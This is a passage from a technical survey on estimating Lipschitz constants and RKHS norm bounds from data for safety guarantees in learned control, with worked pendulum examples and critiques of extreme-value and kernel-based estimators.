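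### Random sampling

The proof above places a cone where the engineer took no samples. If the engineer samples at random, nobody can know in advance where to place the cone so that the samples miss it, and a feature of a given size is unlikely to be missed for long. The probability that n independent uniform samples all miss a feature that fills a fraction p of the domain is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the feature with 99% probability, n must be at least log(0.01)/log(1 − p), which is about 4.6/p when p is small.

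A feature that is 0.1 wide along each axis of the domain [−1, 1]^d has p = 0.05^d. The last column of the table gives the size of an evenly spaced grid that is certain to hit this feature. The grid has 20 points per axis, spaced about 0.095 apart.

| Dimensions d | Random samples for 99% detection | Grid points for certain detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 20 |
| 2 | 1,840 | 400 |
| 4 | 737,000 | 160,000 |
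| 6 | 295 million | 64 million |

Random sampling needs more points than the grid and gives a weaker guarantee, but it has some chance of finding features that are narrow enough to fit between grid points. For any fixed number of samples n, it will still probably miss a feature that is narrow enough. With 737,000 samples in four dimensions, it misses a feature 0.0216 wide per axis, about a fifth of the original width, 99% of the time. At the same height, this narrower feature is also about five times as steep as the original.

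A sample that lands on a feature doesn't necessarily reveal the feature's slope. If one random sample lands on the triangular bump and its neighbours lie well outside, the slopes between that sample and its neighbours are below 20. The engineer learns that the model error is not zero, but may still underestimate L.

*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* uses a result from PAC (probably approximately correct) learning to argue that its estimate is close to the true constant with high probability, given enough data. PAC results limit the fraction of sample pairs that violate an inequality, but not the size of the violation, and a narrow bump can be extremely steep while affecting a tiny fraction of pairs. The estimate approaches the true constant as samples accumulate, but the number of samples needed depends on how narrow the plant's steepest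 feature is, which the engineer does not know.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) study the same difficulty for reachable sets in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*. Their method simulates trajectories from random starting states and estimates the set of end states. Even if the estimate is guaranteed to miss at most a small probability, it can still miss a thin spike that extends far from the rest of the set. To rule this out, they assume that the dynamics have a known Lipschitz constant L, and that the set of starting states has no thin parts and is sampled with at least a minimum density everywhere.

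Even under these assumptions, the number of trajectories needed grows exponentially with the dimension and the time horizon T. Suppose LT = 1 and the target accuracy is a tenth of the starting set's radius. Liu and colleagues' lower bound then implies that any method based on independent random trajectories needs at least about 67,000 of them in four dimensions, and 12 million in six, to succeed with 99% probability on every problem in the class. In their experiments, choosing the starting states adaptively improved the accuracy for a given number of trajectories, but accuracy still worsened as the dimension increased.

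### One-sided inference in statistics

Statisticians found a similar asymmetry when studying probability densities. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) considers quantities such as the number of modes, or peaks, of an unknown density. From random draws, a statistician can conclude with 95% confidence that the density has at least three modes, but generally not that it has at most three.

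Data can give a lower limit on a density's number of modes but no useful upper limit, because an arbitrarily small change to the density can add a mode, while a small enough change cannot remove one. Donoho's method forms a region that contains the true distribution with 95% probability and finds the smallest number of modes of any distribution in that region. The true number is at least this large whenever the region contains the true distribution. The region also contains distributions with arbitrarily many modes, so it gives no useful upper limit.

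Donoho's result is about densities, but Lipschitz constants and RKHS norms behave the same way. Adding 0.001 sin(10⁶x) to a function changes its values by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 1,000. But a small enough change in a steep function's values cannot make it much less steep.

Keslin (2026) applies this idea to Lipschitz constants when the measurements have Gaussian noise, in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*. Despite its title, the paper constructs a lower confidence bound. For each candidate constant λ, it tests whether some function with that constant is close enough to the averaged measurements, using a cutoff that the true function meets with probability 1 − α. The smallest λ that passes exceeds the true constant with probability at most α. As the number of sampled points grows, the test rejects any λ below the true constant with probability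 approaching one.

Keslin notes that an upper bound is impossible unless every point has been sampled, but suggests that a large α makes the estimate more likely to exceed the true constant. The larger estimate comes from fitting the measurements, including their noise, more closely, and does not account for a steep feature between the sampled points.

Low (1997), in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, asks whether an interval for the value of a density at one point can become shorter when the density happens to be smooth. The interval must contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α for every density whose slope is at most M. (Low treats derivatives of any order k; this is the case k = 1.) Take a density from this class whose own largest slope m is below M. For a large enough number n of draws, the expected length of the interval is at least a constant times

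(M − m)^(1/3) n^(−1/3).

For a nearly flat density, m is close to zero, so the assumed M determines the interval's length. An interval that became much shorter because the data looked smooth would miss the true value too often for some other density in the class. The proof compares the density with one that has an extra bump near the point of interest, with a height and width proportional to n^(−1/3). The two densities produce such similar draws that no method can reliably tell which density is the true one. Random variation hides the bump here, rather than a gap between samples as in the earlier example.

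Low states that the same analysis applies to regression, where the data are noisy measurements of a function, as in a learned dynamics model. The theorem is about the length of confidence intervals and does not rule out accurate predictions. Low notes that an estimator can adapt to an unknown degree of smoothness and be nearly as accurate as one designed for that degree. However, it may be impossible to determine from the data how accurate the estimate is.

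Confidence intervals can adapt to a function's unknown smoothness if something is known about its shape. Low cites intervals by Hengartner and Stark that do this when the density is monotone. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* uses shape restrictions because there are usually no useful confidence bands for arbitrary curves. *Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions under shape constraints* (2013) notes that the intervals with the best guaranteed length require smoothness parameters that are unknown in most applications.

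### A limit on the next derivative

A limit on curvature does turn observed slopes into a valid Lipschitz constant. Suppose e has one input, its second derivative is at most M in magnitude, and the samples include both ends of the domain, with gaps of at most s. By the mean value theorem, the slope between two neighbouring samples equals the derivative of e at some point between them. Everywhere else in that gap, the derivative differs from this value by at most Ms. Therefore

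L̂ + Ms

is a valid Lipschitz constant. Because the observed slope is the average of the derivative over the gap, a slightly longer calculation reduces the added term to Ms/2.

With the 21 samples from the bump example and M = 20, the sharper formula gives L = 0 + 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the error bound is 0.05. An engineer who accepts M should use the curvature bound directly, which gives Ms²/8 = 0.025.

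The data do not determine M either. For three neighbouring samples at equal spacing s, |e(z₁) − 2e(z₂) + e(z₃)|/s² is a lower limit on M, just as an observed slope is a lower limit on L. In the example this value is zero everywhere, while a smooth bump of height 1 between two samples would need a curvature of at least 800. With a limit on the third derivative, the engineer could calculate a valid M from the observed values, but would then have to justify that limit.

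Published guarantees for estimated constants depend on assumptions of this kind. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) derives the probability that two random samples reveal nearly the full Lipschitz constant by considering pairs that land in narrow cones around the steepest point. The maximum size of those cones depends on how quickly the gradient changes there. *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) proves how many samples any method needs, with and without noise, and gives an algorithm that achieves the best possible rate without noise and with Gaussian noise. According to *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026), the 2023 paper assumes bounded higher-order derivatives.

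The same regress occurs for RKHS norms. Wenzel and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the norm by assuming that the function is smoother than RKHS membership requires. Under that assumption, the part of the norm that the interpolant misses shrinks at a predictable rate as the samples become denser. The rate is proven, but the method fits its constants to finitely many samples, a step they describe as partly heuristic.

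*Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* describes an alternative for engineers who can draw random functions from a family that represents the unknown function. The Lipschitz constants of the drawn functions then indicate how large the unknown constant is likely to be. This assumes, without checking, that the plant is a typical member of the family. For its own classifier, the paper uses a Lipschitz constant approximated from the data, because neither a derivative limit nor such a family was available.

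### Evidence from outside the samples

The regress can stop at a quantity that the engineer knows independently of the data. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* gives the example of a motor, whose maximum torque limits a second derivative. Suppose a motor can produce at most 2 N·m and turns a load with a moment of inertia of 0.01 kg·m². If nothing else exerts a torque on the load, its angular acceleration never exceeds 200 rad/s². With exact angle measurements every millisecond, the speed at any moment between two measurements differs from the measured average by at most 200 × 0.001/2 = 0.1 rad/s. The acceleration limit comes from the motor's design and from mechanics, so it doesn't depend on whether the recorded angles include a fast movement.

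This limit applies to the angle as a function of time. It also bounds the size of one component of f, the angular acceleration, but not how steeply that component varies with the state. For example, a stiff end stop could make the acceleration change sharply over a small angle. To get a Lipschitz constant for f, an engineer needs a different physical fact, such as the greatest stiffness of any part the load can touch.

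The fact that samples do not prove an assumed constant is not enough reason to reject it, because every prediction about an unmeasured state extrapolates. An average test error applies to future operation only if future states resemble the test states, and the laws of mechanics also go beyond the experiments that support them. Whether the constant is acceptable depends on how good the evidence for it is. A stiffness that a manufacturer measured on many springs is much better evidence than the largest gradient of a neural network fitted to the same samples.

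Stating the constant explicitly also lets other people challenge it. A colleague may know of a contact or a valve that the derivation overlooked, and a single pair of measurements can refute the number. If an engineer assumes L = 2 for the model error, exact residuals of 0 and 0.3 at points 0.1 apart show a slope of 3, so the assumed L is too small. The machine can repeat this test during operation by comparing each new measurement with earlier ones. However, by the time a measurement contradicts L, the machine may already have left the set of states that the safety proof covers.

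## Obtaining a Lipschitz constant

The most reliable Lipschitz constants come from a machine's equations of motion. Bounds on the masses, lengths and friction are enough to bound the slopes, so the engineer does not need exact values. When the equations are unavailable, people usually estimate the constant from samples. Inferring the steepest slope from the observed slopes always requires a further assumption.

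### A pendulum of uncertain length

Consider a pendulum made of a small weight on a light, rigid rod. Its state is the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity ω, and its equations are

dθ/dt = ω,

dω/dt = −(9.81/l) sin θ − cω,

where l is the length in metres and c is the damping per second. Suppose the engineer knows only that l is at least 0.9 and c is between 0 and 0.5.

The Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, has the rows (0, 1) and (−(9.81/l) cos θ, −c). Since 9.81/0.9 = 10.9, its entries are at most 0, 1, 10.9 and 0.5 in magnitude. A matrix stretches a vector by at most the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which here is at most

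√(1 + 10.9² + 0.5²) ≈ 10.96.

This limit holds at every state, so 10.96 is a valid Lipschitz constant for the vector field of every pendulum in the family. An upper limit on the length is unnecessary, because longer pendulums have smaller slopes.

For a discrete-time model with a step of 0.1 s, the engineer needs a constant for the map from one sampled state to the next. If a system has Lipschitz constant L, the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most e^(Lt) in time t, so exp(1.096) ≈ 3.0 is valid. Bounding the gaps in angle and velocity separately gives a smaller constant. The gap in angle grows at a rate no greater than the gap in velocity, and the gap in velocity grows at a rate no greater than 10.9 times the gap in angle, since damping can only shrink it. Combining these two bounds over 0.1 s gives a constant of 1.78. An undamped 0.9 m pendulum near the upright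 position comes arbitrarily close to this value, so no smaller constant is valid for the whole family.

If a motor also applies a torque u, the second equation gains the term u/(ml²), where m is the mass. If the mass is at least 0.5 kg, the slope in u is at most 2.47, and the vector field's Lipschitz constant rises to 11.2.

These numbers depend on the law of motion for a weight on a rigid rod, the strength of gravity, the stated limits, and the absence of any other torque that varies with the state. The last assumption is the easiest to get wrong. A stiff end stop that pushes back with 1,000 N·m per radian adds a slope of more than 1,200 for a 1 kg weight at 0.9 m, and with dry friction at the pivot, no constant is valid. If the pendulum is instead a uniform 0.9 m rod that swings from one end, the coefficient of sin θ is 3 × 9.81/(2 × 0.9) ≈ 16.4, so 10.96 is too small.

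The constant 10.96 is for the plant f, but the error formula needs one for f − g, which physics can also help bound. Suppose the length is also at most 1.1 m, so that 9.81/l is between 8.92 and 10.9. The engineer can build g as the pendulum equation with the middle values, 9.91 and 0.25, as coefficients, plus a neural network that learns the remainder. The remainder's slopes are at most 0.99 in the angle and 0.25 in the velocity, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1.02. The constant of f − g is then at most 1.02 plus that of the network, which the engineer can bound from the weights.

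### Constants from a simulator

For a robot arm with many joints, the engineer may have a simulator but no short equation. The simulator can compute the next state from any starting point, without noise or wear on the arm. The engineer can also vary the simulator's parameters and concentrate the search on the steepest regions. If the code is accessible, interval arithmetic, which carries ranges of values through a calculation, can give an upper bound on the Jacobian over a region. If the engineer can only run the simulator, the largest slope found is a lower bound on the simulator's Lipschitz constant, as with any other samples.

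A constant that is exact for the simulator may still be too small for the real machine. For a simulated pendulum 1 m long with a damping of 0.5, the formula above gives 9.87, but the slope of a 0.9 m pendulum reaches 10.9. Repeating the calculation over the full range of lengths solves this problem, but it does not account for effects that the simulator leaves out or softens, such as the stiff contacts that Parmar, Halm and Posa found missing from common test simulators. Comparing measured slopes with the simulator's constant can expose such an error but cannot rule it out.

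### The largest slope and a safety factor

Strongin (1973) multiplies the largest observed slope L̂ by a factor r greater than 1. Whether the result is valid depends on how much steeper the function can become between samples. With one input, samples at most s apart and a second derivative of at most M, the true constant is at most L̂ + Ms/2. The product rL̂ is therefore valid if

Ms/2 ≤ (r − 1) L̂.

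For L̂ = 2, s = 0.1 and r = 1.5, this requires M to be at most 20. An engineer who chooses a factor of 1.5 implicitly assumes such a limit on curvature. If they can justify the limit, they can add Ms/2 to L̂ directly.

If M is finite and the function is not constant, the product exceeds the true constant once the samples are dense enough. With sparser samples it can fall below the true constant, as it does in the hidden-bump example. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* calls Strongin's overestimates "provably unreliable", and its benchmarks include a function on which they provably fail.

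### Constants that adapt to new data

Calliess's version of Lipschitz interpolation starts with a small constant and raises it only when a new measurement contradicts it. The constant is the largest noise-corrected slope, as defined in the previous section, among the measurements so far. In the earlier example, with measurements of 0 and 0.6 one unit apart and η = 0.1, the constant is 0.4. A new measurement of 0.5 halfway between them raises the constant to 0.6.

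If η is correct, the adapted constant never exceeds the true constant L. Even if it stays too small, the predictions become accurate as the samples become dense. With exact data, the interpolating function passes through every sample and has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, so its error at distance h from a sample is at most 2Lh. But the engineer cannot compute 2Lh without knowing L, and an error bound computed from the adapted constant can be wrong because that constant may be too small.

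In *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, Huang (2023) proves that the predictions of Lipschitz interpolation converge under bounded noise, derives the convergence rate, and extends the results to the version with an adapted constant. Huang also notes that few methods for estimating Lipschitz constants have convergence guarantees.

### Fitting a distribution to the steepest slopes

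Wood and Zhang (1996) try to estimate the steepest slope from the distribution of the steep slopes already found. In a current version of the procedure, described by Zaker, Angeli and Lavaei (2025) in *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks*, the engineer draws pairs of points at most a small distance κ apart, divides the pairs into batches, and keeps the largest slope from each batch. The engineer then fits a distribution to these maxima and uses its upper endpoint as the estimate.

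The choice of distribution comes from the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. As the number of independent draws grows, their rescaled maximum can converge to only three types of distribution, if it converges at all. One of them, the reverse Weibull distribution, has a finite upper end γ:

probability that the maximum is at most w = exp(−((γ − w)/α)^β) for w < γ,

where α sets the scale and β the shape. If the maxima follow this distribution, γ is the smallest valid Lipschitz constant. Zaker and colleagues state that the estimate converges to the true constant if and only if κ shrinks to zero while the number of pairs per batch and the number of batches both grow without limit.

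When measurement noise is independent, very close pairs of points can't be used to estimate the Lipschitz constant, because the noise can dominate the slope between them. Zaker and colleagues therefore assume that the measurement error varies smoothly with the state, as a calibration error might.

Knuth and colleagues do not restrict the distance between the points of a pair, and they add a test of the fit and a safety margin. Their procedure has five steps:

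1. Draw a batch of pairs independently and uniformly from the domain, compute the slope of f − g for each pair, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this with new batches to obtain a set of maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values of γ, α and β that make the maxima most probable. The fit gives an estimate γ̂ and its standard error ξ.
4. Apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted cumulative distribution and that of the observed maxima. Report failure if a gap this large would occur less than 5% of the time under the fitted distribution.
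5. Otherwise, return γ̂ + zξ, the upper end of a confidence interval. Here z is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with the chosen probability ρ.

All the experiments use ρ = 0.975, for which z is 1.96. Since the fitted upper end cannot lie below any of the maxima, the result is at least as large as every sampled slope, but it can still be smaller than the true constant.

### The quadrotor and robot-arm experiments

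Knuth and colleagues applied the procedure to the two-state system, the quadrotor and the robot arm described earlier. The arm had one task in free space and one with an obstacle, each with its own learned model. They estimated the constants from points they had not used for training.

| | Two-state system | Quadrotor | Arm, free space | Arm, obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training points | 9,000 | 9 million | 2,475 | 15,266 |
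| Points for estimating L | 1,000 | 1 million | 275 | 1,696 |
| p-value of the fit test | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Fitted upper end γ̂ | 0.117 | 0.205 | 0.087 | 0.156 |
| Added margin | 0.0007 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Resulting error bound ε | 0.215 | 0.134 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Worst tracking error | 0.199 | about 0.01 | 0.038 | 0.107 |

The tracking error stayed below the bound in every run. Over 100 quadrotor plans, the largest tracking error in each plan averaged 0.003, compared with 10.6 for a planner that used the learned model without accounting for where it was accurate. The quadrotor also flew 500 different plans past obstacles without a collision, and the arm completed 20 plans around a table.

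These results show that the whole method works well in simulation, but they are weak evidence that the estimated constants are valid. The plans cover only a small part of the domain, and the quadrotor's errors were so far below the bound that they might have stayed below it even with a much smaller constant. The experiments did not compare the estimates with the true constants of f − g.

### What the stated probability covers

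The 97.5% is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches, as Knuth and colleagues acknowledge. For a finite batch, the theorem does not specify the distribution of the maximum or how far that distribution is from a reverse Weibull.

The difference can be large. Suppose f − g is a smooth function on [−1, 1] with a Lipschitz constant of 1, plus a triangular bump that is 0.001 high and 0.000002 wide. The sides of the bump have a slope of 1,000, but it covers a millionth of the domain. If the procedure draws 100,000 pairs, all 200,000 points miss the bump with a probability of about 82%. When they do, the maxima, the fitted distribution and the p-value are the same as if the bump did not exist, and the estimate is close to 1. A constant with a stated confidence of 97.5% is therefore valid at most about 18% of the time.

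This example also shows why passing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not prove that the maxima follow the fitted distribution. The test can reject a poor fit, but a high p-value means only that the observed maxima are consistent with the distribution. The test is most sensitive near the middle of the distribution, whereas the Lipschitz constant depends on the upper end. It also rejects too rarely when the parameters are fitted to the same maxima, because the fitted distribution matches them more closely than one chosen beforehand would.

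The standard error measures how precisely the maxima determine γ, assuming that the reverse Weibull distribution is correct. It is about 0.0056 for the quadrotor, so raising the stated confidence from 97.5% to 99.999% would increase the constant by only 6%, from 0.216 to 0.229. The nominal risk would fall from 1 in 40 to 1 in 100,000, but the larger constant would provide almost no extra protection against a steep feature that the samples missed.

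The procedure also assumes independent pairs. The 275 points for the arm form only 137 pairs if each point is used at most once, which is enough for 13 batches of 10. Reusing points gives up to 37,675 pairs, but slopes from pairs that share a point are not independent.

The choice of domain introduces a further bias. Knuth and colleagues enlarge the radius r of the balls around the training points in steps, re-estimate the Lipschitz constant each time, and stop once r exceeds the error bound ε. A low estimate makes ε smaller, so the search is more likely to stop when the estimate is too low. The stated probability does not account for this bias.

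Their full guarantee has probability ρ³ because it needs three valid constants. The learned model has the form g(x, u) = g₀(x) + g₁(x)u, and the planner must ensure that the controller always has an input that takes the model to the next planned state. During planning, the actual state is known only to be within ε of the planned one, so this check also requires Lipschitz constants for g₀ and g₁. With ρ = 0.975 and estimates from independent samples, all three constants are valid with probability at least 0.975³ ≈ 0.927. Without independence, the three failure probabilities add up to at most 0.075, so the probability is still at least 0.925.

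For the quadrotor and the arm, g₀(x) = x, which has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Only two constants are then uncertain, so the figure rises to 0.975² ≈ 0.951. The function g₁ is a known network, so an upper bound on its constant, computed from its weights, could replace another estimate. Knuth and colleagues report that the tightest available method could not handle networks as large as theirs, which had 4,000 hidden units, and that faster methods give looser bounds.

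The probability applies once, to the constants, so it does not fall with each new trajectory. But if a constant is too small, the guarantee is unfounded for every plan that relies on it.

### Kernel density estimation

*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* estimates the distribution of all observed slopes instead of only the batch maxima. It centers a small hump on each slope and averages the humps into a smooth density. The Lipschitz estimate is the largest slope at which this density is at least a small threshold β. It is usually slightly above the largest observed slope because the humps have some width.

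The paper's convergence proof, mentioned in the previous section, covers only the largest observed slope. It assumes that the function is twice continuously differentiable and reaches its steepest slope within the region enclosed by the samples. With d inputs and n random samples, the probability that the largest observed slope falls short of the true constant by more than a small multiple of δ is at most 3 exp(−Cnδ^(2d−1)), where C is a constant that depends on d. Under this bound, halving the shortfall with the same confidence takes twice as many samples for one input, 2,048 times as many for six, and 8.4 million times as many for twelve.

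The theorem does not show that the density estimate exceeds the true constant. The evidence is a test on five functions of one variable, with 100 or 500 samples and 100 runs per setting, in which every estimate did exceed it. For the benchmark on which Strongin's method fails, the true constant is 8.378, and the average estimate with β = 0.01 was 8.97 from 100 samples and 8.51 from 500. However, some of the functions are easy cases. For example, the slope of x − x³/3 on [−1, 1] is within 10% of its maximum on almost a third of the domain.

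The threshold can also discard the steepest observed slope, which is the most important evidence. One hundred samples give 9,900 slopes, with each pair counted twice. If one pair has a much steeper slope than the rest, then with Gaussian humps and β = 0.01, it lifts the density above the threshold only when the humps' width parameter is below about 0.008. Otherwise, the estimate can be smaller than a slope the engineer has already measured. When the data are exact, taking the larger of the estimate and the largest observed slope avoids this.

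### Least squares in small cells

Huang and colleagues designed their estimator to handle noise. It divides the input space into cells, fits a linear function to the measurements in each cell by least squares, and takes the steepest slope as its estimate. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, fitting 100 evenly spread samples in a cell 0.1 wide gives a slope with a standard error of about 0.17, compared with about 71 for the slope between two single measurements 0.001 apart.

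The fit also averages out real features that are narrower than a cell. With one input, the least-squares slope is a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of samples in the cell, so with exact data it never exceeds the true constant. In the hidden-bump example, a cell from 0.3 to 0.4 contains a slope of 20 on one side and −20 on the other. A fit to evenly spread samples gives a slope of zero regardless of the number of samples, so the cells must shrink as data accumulate.

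Smaller cells contain fewer samples, so noise affects their slopes more. If the function has bounded second derivatives and the engineer chooses the cell size that best balances noise against the error from the slope varying within a cell, halving the total error with d inputs takes about 2^(d+4) times as many samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is 32 times as many for one input and 1,024 times as many for six. Without noise, the factors are 2 and 64.

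Huang and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the true constant under general noise assumptions, and they give guarantees for finite samples. The method runs with little or no prior knowledge of the function, but its estimate is not necessarily a valid Lipschitz constant. With noise, the estimate can be above or below the true value. To turn it into an upper bound, the engineer needs to know how far below the true value it can be. With one input and exact data, adding M times the cell width is enough if every cell contains at least two samples, but M must be obtained separately.

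### Methods in current use

Recent papers still use the extreme-value method. Zaker and colleagues apply it to a network of 10,000 oscillators with unknown dynamics and noisy measurements, to prove that all trajectories converge towards each other. Their proof needs four Lipschitz constants. They compute three from functions they construct themselves, and only have to estimate the fourth, which is that of the measured dynamics. They describe the guarantee as certain if that constant is given. If it comes from data, the guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate.

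Other papers use simpler estimates, such as the slopes between recorded transitions in the 2026 heating-control paper, or assume a value. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, write that people usually choose a large number when they cannot compute the constant. Their algorithm lets a controller explore only states and actions it can prove safe, using the Lipschitz constant to predict what lies just outside the explored region. One test system is linear, with position and velocity as its states, so its constant is known to be √3 ≈ 1.73. The algorithm eventually explored the entire safe region when the assumed constant was 1.73 or 1.90, but stopped after exploring 1.08% of that region when it was 2.00.

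Such losses make a very cautious guess unattractive. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with an overestimate and lowering it until the algorithm finds a reasonable solution, while never going below the true constant. An engineer who does not know the true constant cannot check whether the estimate has fallen below it. A larger explored region could mean that the estimate is now close to the true constant, or that it is already too small and the algorithm is treating unsafe actions as safe.

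## Obtaining an RKHS norm bound

Engineers can often state how steeply a machine's response varies, because quantities such as spring stiffness are themselves slopes. They can seldom state an RKHS norm, which combines a function's values and derivatives over the whole domain and depends on the kernel as well as the machine. For example, sin(2πx) on [−1, 1] has a Lipschitz constant of 2π ≈ 6.28 regardless of the kernel, but its RKHS norm is 4.5 for the exponential kernel, and 21 and 65 for the two smoother Matérn kernels that Wenzel and colleagues tested.

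### Why physical knowledge seldom gives a norm

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review the known formulas for the RKHS norm and find none that gives a numerical bound from realistic knowledge about a plant. For any kernel, the norm is the limit of the interpolants' norms as samples fill the domain, but computing it this way requires exact values of f everywhere. For many kernels, it is also a weighted sum of squared coefficients in a series, or a weighted integral over the function's frequencies that gives high frequencies the most weight. These formulas show what the norm penalises, but to get a number from them, an engineer would need limits on all the coefficients or on the whole spectrum. The frequencies describe how f varies from state to state, so a frequency response measured over time does not provide them.

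Bounds on derivatives are the closest to what engineers usually know. For the exponential kernel with one input, a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the values of f are enough, as shown earlier. For a Matérn kernel with α = 1 and six inputs, the engineer would need bounds on all derivatives up to order 4. Even these would bound the norm only up to a constant factor, which someone would have to work out for that kernel and domain.

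Choosing a very large B to be safe is also difficult because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, it is unclear what counts as large. They study SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller by trying only settings it can show to be safe. According to their paper, every implementation they know of replaces the factor β, which contains B, with a heuristic value, usually a constant. This invalidates the guarantee. Their own algorithm uses a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit to decide which settings are safe, and a Gaussian process only to choose among them. If the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are valid, a poor kernel can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

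### Norms from equations of motion

An engineer who has the equations can sometimes calculate a valid B. Take the pendulum of the previous section, with a length of at least 0.9 m and damping c between 0 and 0.5, and restrict the angle θ and the angular velocity ω to [−1, 1]. The unknown component of f is

dω/dt = −(9.81/l) sin θ − cω.

The kernel exp(−|θ − θ′| − |ω − ω′|) is the product of an exponential kernel in each variable, so the norm of a function a(θ)b(ω) is the norm of a times the norm of b. The integral formula for the exponential kernel gives a norm of 1.307 for sin θ, 1.528 for ω and 1.414 for the constant 1. The two terms of the equation therefore have norms of at most 10.9 × 1.307 × 1.414 ≈ 20.15 and 0.5 × 1.528 × 1.414 ≈ 1.08. By the triangle inequality, B = 21.3 is a valid bound for every pendulum in the family.

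The calculation works because both terms are products of simple functions and the kernel has an explicit norm. No B exists for this pendulum with the squared-exponential kernel, because that kernel's RKHS excludes sin θ for the same reason it excludes the linear damping term.

When g is a weighted sum of kernel functions, its RKHS norm can be computed directly from the weights and the kernel values between the centers, but the plant rarely has this form.

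### Scaling the interpolant's norm, or watching it grow

When the equations for f are unknown, estimates of its norm usually start from the norm of the minimum-norm interpolant, which is a lower bound. For the function x² on [−1, 1] and the exponential kernel with ℓ = 1, the true norm is 1.5916. The interpolants through 5, 9 and 17 evenly spaced samples, including both endpoints, have norms of 1.5732, 1.5870 and 1.5905.

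The simplest estimate multiplies the interpolant's norm by a safety factor. Jang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees*, suggest this as one practical option. Their controller uses an interpolant that maps a desired output and recent measurements to a control input, and their proof assumes a valid norm bound. They call finding a reliable bound that is not too conservative an open problem. (Their formula for the interpolant's norm, uᵀK⁻¹u, is actually its square, so an engineer should take the root before scaling.)

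For x², a factor of 1.02 is enough even with five samples. But if the plant is −x plus the hidden bump between 0.3 and 0.4, the factor must be at least 3.1, because the plant's norm is 4.73 and the interpolant through the 21 samples has a norm of 1.527. The plant −x gives the same samples, yet a factor of 1.001 is enough for it.

A second approach is to track the interpolant's norm as the number of samples increases. Wenzel and colleagues credit the idea to *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022), but note that the paper gives no systematic way to turn the norm's growth into an estimate. For x², the norm rises by 0.0138 and then by 0.0035, which suggests that little growth remains.

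Estimating the norm bound B from samples is a problem when the machine producing them must stay safe, because B is needed before sampling starts. Hashimoto and colleagues split the dynamics into known and unknown parts and assume such a bound for each component of the unknown part. Their algorithm explores only where it can prove that the state will stay in a safe set, so it needs an initial safe region. They suggest calculating this region from the assumed B before any exploration, so an engineer cannot get the initial B by watching the norm grow during exploration.

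### Extrapolating with an assumed exponential law

In *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023) use a formula rather than observation to obtain an RKHS norm bound. Model predictive control (MPC) computes each control input by solving an optimisation problem, which can take too long for a machine with fast dynamics. They solve the problem beforehand at many states and interpolate the results. The unknown function is therefore the controller, which they can evaluate without noise at any state they choose.

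On a grid with n samples per axis, they assume that the interpolant's norm follows

N(n) = Γ exp(−τ/n).

They compute the norm on two grids, add a small margin to each value, and solve for Γ and τ. The limit Γ then serves as B. Leaving out the margin, the solution is

log Γ = (n₂ log N₂ − n₁ log N₁)/(n₂ − n₁).

For x² with 5 and 9 samples, this gives Γ = 1.604, slightly above the true norm of 1.592. For |x|^(3/4), the two interpolants have norms of 1.5531 and 1.5670, so Γ = 1.585, which is below the true norm of 1.589.

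Whether the formula overestimates or underestimates the norm depends on how fast the norm converges. The exponential law implies that the remaining gap to the limit shrinks like 1/n. For x², the gap shrinks faster, like 1/n², so the formula overestimates the norm. For |x|^(3/4), whose slope is unbounded at zero, the gap shrinks only like 1/√n, so the formula underestimates it. Tokmak and colleagues call the extrapolation heuristic, and their guaranteed error bounds assume that the extrapolated limit is at least the true norm.

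Their algorithm also divides the domain into cubes and estimates a separate norm for each, which can make an error bound much tighter. In an earlier example, a bump of height 1 in each of 20 gaps required B = 20 and gave an error bound of 4.47. If the engineer splits the domain at the samples, each part contains one bump with a norm of 4.47, and the error bound there is 1.00. But every local estimate must then be valid, and the engineer has fewer samples for each one.

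### Random functions and a statistical guarantee

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm from simulated functions that agree with the data. They use the estimate in an algorithm like SafeOpt, where f is a controller's performance as a function of its settings. The procedure is:

1. Build a random function as a weighted sum of several hundred kernel humps. Centre the first humps at the samples, and draw the other centres uniformly from the domain.
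2. Draw the weights of these other humps uniformly between −a and a. The experiments use a = 1.
3. Choose the weights of the first humps so that the function passes through the measurements, allowing for noise.
4. Repeat this to get 1,000 functions, sort them by norm, discard the largest few norms and return the largest that remains.

A formula sets the number of norms to discard. With the paper's settings, this number is almost 80, and B is guaranteed, with 99% confidence over the random functions, to be at least ‖f‖ with probability 90%. A recurrent neural network also supplies a starting value, which can raise the estimate, but the guarantee does not depend on it.

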